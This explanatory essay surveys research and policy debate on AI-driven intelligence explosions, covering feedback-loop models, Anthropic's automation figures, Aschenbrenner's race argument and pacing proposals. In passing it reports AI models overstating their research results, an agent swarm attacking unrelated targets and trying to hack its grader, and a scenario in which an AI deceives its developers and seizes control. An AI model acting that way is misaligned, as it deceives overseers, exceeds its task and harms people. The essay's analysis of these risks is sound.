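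Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by choosing only the most informative ones. Below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping. Suppose thinking and compute have equal weight in the standard formula, and thinking increases a hundredfold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and further thinking could not raise it beyond that.

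Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the real figure from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that suggests that compute can stand in for people. They fitted two models:

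- In the baseline model, what matters is the raw amount of research compute. The elasticity comes out at 2.58, so thinking and compute are good substitutes, and an explosion depends on r as before.
- In the other model, what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The elasticity comes out at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

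Under the second model, software progress could lead to an intelligence explosion only if each discovery made the next one easier, even without more researchers. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data are too thin to choose between the models. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A different ratio would not change the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The baseline result is also less stable than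 Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell below 1, from 2.58 to 0.89.

Small experiments are one possible way around the bottleneck. If AI researchers kept getting better at predicting a large model's behavior from small tests, they could skip many large experiments. A fixed level of skill at this would only postpone the shortage.

Training compute might be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. If companies stopped adding chips, such improvements might soon stop helping. But companies have been buying more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed number. AI researchers with no new chips would have a strong reason to look, though nobody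 knows what they would find.

### What the 2026 models add

Forethought's calculations begin when AI does all the research, which has not happened yet. Tadepalli instead models the period in which AI takes over one task after another, and finds that an explosion needs two conditions. The computing power needed to run AI must fall quickly enough, because that determines how many artificial researchers can run on existing chips. AI must also learn new tasks quickly enough, or the people doing the remaining ones will limit the pace of research. Neither condition can make up for the other. An AI that learned every task but never became more efficient would spread the same computing power over more work.

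To measure the second condition, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people, so three doublings would leave people with about 6% of the work they started with. After allowing for the part of this progress that comes from extra chips, Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45, and anything above 1 meets the condition.

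On the central estimates, both conditions hold, one comfortably and one barely. Tadepalli then drew values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, AI learned new tasks fast enough but did not become cheap fast enough. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws only reflect how widely the published estimates vary. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input. In the fifth of draws with the fastest gains, 85% produced an explosion, while none did in the slowest fifth.

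The estimate of 3.45 for capability is probably less secure than it looks. It assumes that AI research has roughly the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's 96 test tasks, and that a task is hard for AI because it takes people a long time. But choosing which problem to work on might take a good researcher an hour and still be beyond an AI that can write software for days. The model behind the estimate also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it does not address the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

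Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop from end to end. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models. Their calculation is roughly this:

1. Past data suggest that gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more software efficiency.
2. The return to research is about 1, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research.
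3. The loop therefore sustains its own acceleration only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.
4. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put their productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. If AI had been no help at the start, that is a gain of 9% per point.

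A fourfold productivity gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the 15% threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet accelerating by itself, though the figure seems to be rising. Staff would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. The researchers also think that fourfold is an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, it was only 4% per point.

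Step 2 is less certain than the conclusion suggests, because it relies on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which covers the whole process of building a model. That figure would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. As with r, the answer depends mostly on how fast software is improving, which the companies know much better than outsiders do.

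They also explain how the loop could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would look explosive for a time, then slow to the pace of the process AI could not improve.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold differently, using a number analogous to the reproduction number of a disease. It measures how much an improvement in AI boosts later research relative to how much harder the next improvement has become. When it is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next. Burtsev stresses that the speed of progress is a bad guide to this number. A company that doubles its spending may progress much faster without changing the number, and a loop that has just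 passed 1 may look ordinary.

Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can pass the threshold together when none would alone. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, their combined number is 1.1. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss a runaway across the industry.

The time each generation takes limits the loop's speed, however strong the loop is. If the number is 1.5 and a new model takes six months to develop, a small lead can grow by at most half every six months, and adding researchers speeds this up only if they shorten the cycle. For a similar reason, Ord suggests in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that governments require companies to report how long each cycle takes.

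### Loops through the economy

Better AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled such loops in an April 2026 working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, in this framework, whether AI progress accelerates depends on the combined strength of all the loops. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out by itself, but another 0.4 from investment in chips and data would take the total past 1, and progress would accelerate. The investment loops are slower than the software loop because they require raising money and building factories. Cunningham and colleagues left them out of their own calculation.

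This part of the research comes closest to Nick Land's subject, but it doesn't test his claim that capital is itself an intelligence. If economists found that investment and AI speed each other up, Land would have expected it, but so would anyone who thinks owners invest to make a profit. Measurements of software could likewise show that AI improves AI without showing that the market has goals of its own.

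### Anthropic's figures

The models require evidence about what happens inside AI companies, and Anthropic has published the most. Its *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), is the source of the first four rows of the table, and the last is the figure that GovAI cites.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
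| Code added per engineer per day | 1, the 2024 level | 8 times that, spring 2026 |
| How much faster Claude could make a small training program run | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher who had gone off course | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development done with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

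The figures on code show that AI does a large part of the work of building AI, so in that sense the loop is closing. They are much weaker evidence about the speed of that work. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value. Code review has also become a bottleneck, because engineers now have so much code to check.

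The training program is a better test of skill, because a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster. But the goal and the checks were fixed in advance, and the size of the gain depends on how slow the original program was. Anthropic says nobody should read the gain as a speed-up of real training.

The next-step test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whose idea for the next step was better. The share of moments at which Claude's idea was judged better rose from 51% to 64% across models. This rise is informative because every model faced the same moments, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, who were easy to beat at these moments. At 127 other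 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not work as well on full-size models.

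The rise from 1% to 26% is the most direct evidence that AI research is starting to feed on itself. The figures probably come from an Anthropic catalogue that Tadepalli describes, which sorts the company's research into 378 kinds of task, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each one. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or see which tasks remain. Even if the 26% is accurate, it implies a fairly modest gain in speed. If AI did that share of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if experiments are the main delay.

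### From staff productivity to progress

Surveys are the usual way to measure how much AI speeds up research as a whole. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its researchers to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and recommended a larger sample and different framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It added that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

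Even a correct figure for staff productivity would not settle how fast AI improves. Anthropic once estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes that to mean about a fortyfold gain and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. In the simplest model of a bottleneck, this large gap reflects a modest difference in the share of work that cannot be sped up, which is about 49% for the fortyfold estimate and about 38% for the fivefold one. Nobody has measured that share well enough to say which estimate is right.

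From August to October 2026, METR studied progress at Anthropic directly, using internal data, staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of this speed-up, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, since AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of model training.

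This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research. It comes from an outside organisation with access to private data, and it is based on measurements of the models rather than the staff's self-assessments. But a doubling of speed could be a one-time increase, like Ord's example of a loop that makes research ten times faster but no faster after that. An explosion would require the speed to keep rising, and one comparison between two periods cannot show whether it will.

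Public test scores also show faster progress, but for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Epoch AI dates the change on its capabilities index to April 2024, when progress became about 90% faster. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at that time, so AI doing research can hardly have been the main cause. This timing is a problem for anyone who cites the acceleration as proof of a feedback loop. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning.

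### Research without an answer key

Two studies by outside researchers gave AI harder tests of independent research, and it did badly on both. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results.

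In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These tests cover only one method and two questions, which cannot represent all AI research, and newer models have appeared since. The tests still expose a weakness in Anthropic's figures, most of which come from work where people had already chosen the goal or could easily check the result. An AI that exaggerates its findings could also slow a laboratory down, because someone has to work out which ones are true.

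Favaro and Clark reply that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. They argue that if people only chose directions, each could steer far more work than before. This is a good argument that AI will make research faster, but a weaker one for an explosion, because in Tadepalli's model the human work that resists automation is what prevents one.

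Some forecasts of the loop are about whether it will close, and others are about how much it will speed up progress. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. In a METR study in August 2025, experts and forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. Someone could consistently accept both Clark's forecast and these, since an AI might build its successor no faster than people would have.

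### If checkable tasks are the easy part

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a sceptical position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also think people and organisations, which change slowly, will determine how soon AI transforms society.

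The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues fit the first of these claims well. Anthropic's records are evidence against it. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged those sessions, and the "open-ended" tasks include some where it is obvious in the end whether the fix worked, such as finding out why a program keeps crashing.

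A gap between the two kinds of task would not necessarily prevent a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, mathematics and code while its other abilities improve slowly. Much of AI research is easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a training run cheaper. This acceleration might later produce learning methods that improve AI's other abilities too, or it might run out of improvements that tests can detect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Even an infinite time horizon on METR's scale would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of task METR uses. The model could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having new ideas.

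Anthropic largely agrees with the claim about society. It expects that even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait decades to learn a drug's long-term effects, and could not make an election happen early. But slow institutions limit the effects of AI much more than they limit AI research, which a company can do on its own computers with few people. Institutions might therefore have less time to adapt when they need more.

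## The explosion as a reason to race and to slow down, 2024–2026

Bostrom argued in 2014 that if AI research speeds itself up fast enough, even a modest lead could become decisive. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner used this idea to argue for an American race to superintelligence. OpenAI had fired him that April. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his explanation that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he had a financial interest in the technology he was describing.

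Others saw the same prospect as a reason to slow down. By late 2026 the head of one leading AI company was making both arguments.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

The argument spans two of the essays, *From AGI to Superintelligence* and *The Free World Must Prevail*. The first opens with Good's 1965 passage on the ultraintelligent machine but omits his condition that the machine be docile. The table lists the steps of the argument and what each requires besides an intelligence explosion.

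| Step | What it needs besides an explosion |
|---|---|
| 1. By about the end of 2027, AI can do the work of the best AI researchers, and a company can run the equivalent of 100 million of them. | Nothing. This is the feedback loop closing. |
| 2. They fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. | Nothing. This is the explosion. |
| 3. The resulting superintelligence speeds up military technology in the same way. | Factories and weapons tests have to keep up, or software alone has to win wars. |
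| 4. A lead of a few years, or even a few months, becomes decisive. | The leader has to keep its secrets, and use its lead before rivals catch up or attack. |
| 5. China can compete. | China needs enough chips and electricity, and either good algorithms or good spies. |
| 6. No treaty would prevent the race. | Cheating has to be tempting and hard to detect in time. |
| 7. The United States must therefore get there first and stay ahead. | Americans have to be able to control the machine, and have to use it better than their rivals would. |

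Aschenbrenner is fairly careful about step 2. He thinks a million times as much research effort would speed up progress only about tenfold, mainly because computing power is limited. He credits the best counterargument to a friend, James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading companies' progress because they lack computing power, and that artificial researchers might lack it too. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other problems and did not know the companies' methods.

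Aschenbrenner also describes a slower path, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, 3 times in 2027–28 and 10 times by 2028–29. Kannegieter (2024) wrote in Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the slower path has held up well so far, since METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

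His evidence that the acceleration would last is thinner. He reasons that algorithms became a hundred times more efficient in four years while a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. This implies an r of 2, above the central estimates in later studies, and the calculation leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments. But he points out that the loop does not have to sustain itself, because such a large one-time increase in the research workforce might carry progress a long way before it slowed.

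### What a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner illustrates steps 3 and 4 with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's.

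At ten times the usual speed, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress, which fits the comparison, but a three-month lead is worth only two and a half years. For a three-month lead to be worth 20 years, military technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner's claim that "mere months" could be decisive therefore depends on the possibility that AI could go in a few months from roughly human level to being good enough at hacking to shut down an enemy's forces, before anyone had built new weapons. That may be true, but a fast explosion does not establish that armies defend their computers badly enough for it to happen.

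In a paper on international security, OpenAI notes that broad technological advances and long-run economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If AI follows that pattern, a country would need time to turn a lead in AI into military power, and its rivals could use that time too.

Aschenbrenner's case that China could compete was detailed by the standards of 2024. He argued that Chinese factories could already make good enough chips, though somewhat worse than Nvidia's. Over the previous decade, China had also added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms, but he thought their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms, or even a finished automated researcher.

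He thinks a treaty on superintelligence would be like a treaty banning all nuclear weapons, because a country that cheated for a few months might win outright. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained little. If both had agreed to have none, a few secret weapons would have been decisive.

Step 7 combines a political judgement with a technical assumption. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, using robot police who never disobey. He says he trusts democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. The technical assumption is that the winner of the race could control the superintelligence it built. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to do this, there would be no advantage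 in winning.

Aschenbrenner expects the explosion to be dangerous and thinks the leading country might have to stop for six months in the middle of it to work on safety. It could do that with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He wants the United States to race now partly so that it will have enough of a lead to slow down later.

### The argument reaches Washington

According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), one of the essays' main predictions is that superintelligence will be America's "most important national defense project". In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission similarly advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The recommendation cited no Chinese project with the same aim.

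Some military writers also took up the idea. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that would help the free world win the race and survive winning it.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used the feedback loop to defend restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He argued that if China could not get millions of such chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI for a while, and that this lead might become lasting because AI can help to build better AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as writing a year later that China was several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to help it during the "critical period". His proposal is more modest than Aschenbrenner's, because export controls can lengthen a lead without requiring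 the leader to go faster.

Sam Altman has described the explosion in much calmer terms. At the start of 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence, in a post quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* That June, in "The Gentle Singularity", he said the takeoff had already begun and called AI's help with AI research an early, "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He expected people to experience the singularity gradually and get used to each new wonder. He did not argue for beating China. He wanted companies to solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His essay gives readers a reason not to be alarmed, but a transition that feels gradual to the public can still move too fast for the people responsible for checking AI systems.

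### Two stories and a threat

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, presents the race as a story with two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, which leaves China only a few months behind. Then OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

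In one ending, the committee keeps going because China is so close. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it, both countries gradually hand over control, and around 2030 the machines kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee restricts the system and brings in outside researchers, who rebuild from an older model that is easier to monitor. The government gives OpenBrain most of the other American companies' computing power, so the company stays ahead despite the delay. Humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

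The second ending illustrates what a successful slowdown would require, though the writers did not recommend it as a plan, and a story cannot show that either outcome is likely. In that ending, OpenBrain is far enough ahead to delay, and a few months are enough to solve the safety problem. Lifland no longer thinks a short delay would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), a post for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, he writes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

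Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a lead could be decisive and argue that a race would fail for that reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes deterrence through "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and if necessary bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. The three also want countries to secure their own supplies of chips, so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut them off, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

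The proposal exposes a problem with Aschenbrenner's fourth step. The more decisive a lead would be, the more reason a rival has to attack before it is too late. Aschenbrenner warns of "tremendous" incentives to strike first, and thinks superintelligence could locate and destroy another country's nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that believed this might attack before its rival developed superintelligence.

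But sabotage works as a deterrent only if rivals can see the attempt in time. Satellites can easily spot a huge new data centre being built. A software explosion might take place within a few months in existing data centres, with nothing new to photograph. Rivals would then depend on spies, and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. This kind of deterrence is much more believable in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

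### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI could soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They observed that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

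Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

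Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone coherently. He compared studying deception in them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought researchers now had systems worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

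Some arguments for pacing came from people who did not fear the technology. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argued that slower development would be smoother and therefore faster in the end, a position very different from effective accelerationism.

The 28 September paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* brought many of these concerns together. It comes from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, as Stan (2026) reports in *"The window for action may close"*, although GovAI also lists it among its publications. More than 20 people wrote it in a personal capacity, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.

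They argue that once AI matches expert researchers, one company could run a workforce equal to millions of them. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They describe several dangers:

- AI-assisted pandemics, cyberattacks or unemployment could arrive faster than society can adapt.
- People might lose control of superintelligent systems, which in the worst case could mean human extinction.
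- A modest lead could become decisive. Even the prospect of this could start a war, and an actual decisive lead could free a state, a company or one branch of a government from any check on its power.

The last of these is also Aschenbrenner's fourth step, but he wants the United States to win, whereas Hinton and the others want international agreements that would let countries slow down "without fear of falling behind", with ways to check compliance worked out beforehand. They also want governments to settle in advance how deterrence would work during an explosion, so that nobody escalates by mistake.

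Most of their other requests are for ways to see what happens inside AI companies and to intervene. Companies would have to report how much of their research they had automated and how fast their models were improving. Governments would develop limits on how fast capabilities could grow, ways to shut down dangerous experiments, and emergency plans for a loss of control over AI.

The AI pioneers do not say that an explosion is certain. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they say limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent one. They want governments to act before the question is settled, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

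The list of signatories is good evidence that people in charge of building AI take the idea seriously, but not that all experts agree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical than staff at the leading companies. Company staff have seen more of the private evidence, but they also work among people who believe in an intelligence explosion and whose shares gain value if that belief is true. Most of the researchers expected companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell who is right.

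The White House chose a lighter approach. On 29 September, the day after the paper came out, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

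### Six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting on its own, had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

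The second measure acts on the feedback loop directly. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei regards this experiment as a small first step towards a legal speed limit. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator to be able to extend it.

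In the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, delaying the training run by six weeks postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Research continues during the delay, so when the run starts it can use whatever the company has learned by then. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

A waiting period should have more effect because it applies again to every new model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates alongside those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same model of AI progress. Both sets of estimates assume that the waiting requirement stays in force throughout the takeoff.

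| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. None comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of the loop, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. But the same reason for short delays would apply in most models of the loop.

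Critics of the announcement mostly thought it too weak. In September the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that his comparison should have used 85 rather than 50.

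In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the announcement. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that this still encourages everyone to race to superintelligence, and that it isn't worth doing if the best company's practices are inadequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leader has more power to improve the other companies' practices.

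Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a stronger measure in Congress, the proposed SAFE AI Act. It would allow the government to require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for unintentional harm that their models do to others. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Even if it passed into law in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, around the time when the September paper's extrapolations have AI completing months of research by itself.

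### Would racing keep the United States ahead?

Critics doubt that a lead would last. On Aschenbrenner's figures, algorithms normally become about three times as efficient each year, so a leader two months ahead of a rival on exactly the same path would usually have algorithms about 20% more efficient. During an explosion that improves algorithms 100,000-fold in a year, the same two months would make the leader's almost seven times as efficient as the rival's. But once progress levels off, the rival would catch up two months later, unless the leader had used its advantage to stop the rival.

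Aschenbrenner would use the American lead to make a deal. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. This could work if Chinese leaders believed the promise, but they would be trusting a country about to become far stronger than theirs. They would also have most reason to sabotage American data centres just before the offer.

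Whether China is racing is also uncertain. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" its government woke up to AGI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. China has good AI companies, and the founder of one of them, DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his goal, but this does not show that the state is trying to set off an intelligence explosion. The government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 was mainly about spreading AI through industry and public services.

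Defenders of racing reply that nobody can be sure of a rival's plans, and that wrongly assuming China was not racing would be worse than wrongly assuming it was. This is reasonable if racing does little harm, but much less so if racing makes a loss of control more likely, or if an American crash programme persuades China to start one. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a little evidence that the two governments can cooperate. But a hotline is a long way from an agreement to slow down, and Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful".

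The most serious criticism is that racing uses up the time needed for safety work. Racers answer that if careful countries slow down, careless ones will take the lead. Amodei accepts a version of this and calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He supports tighter export controls so that the United States can slow down and stay ahead. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

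Slowing down may also shrink the American lead less than racers assume. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms. Aschenbrenner's own account of espionage supports this. If China can take whatever American companies discover, going faster speeds up both countries, and only better security would widen the gap. Anthropic's delay, which was partly for security, could therefore make sense even to someone who cared only about winning.

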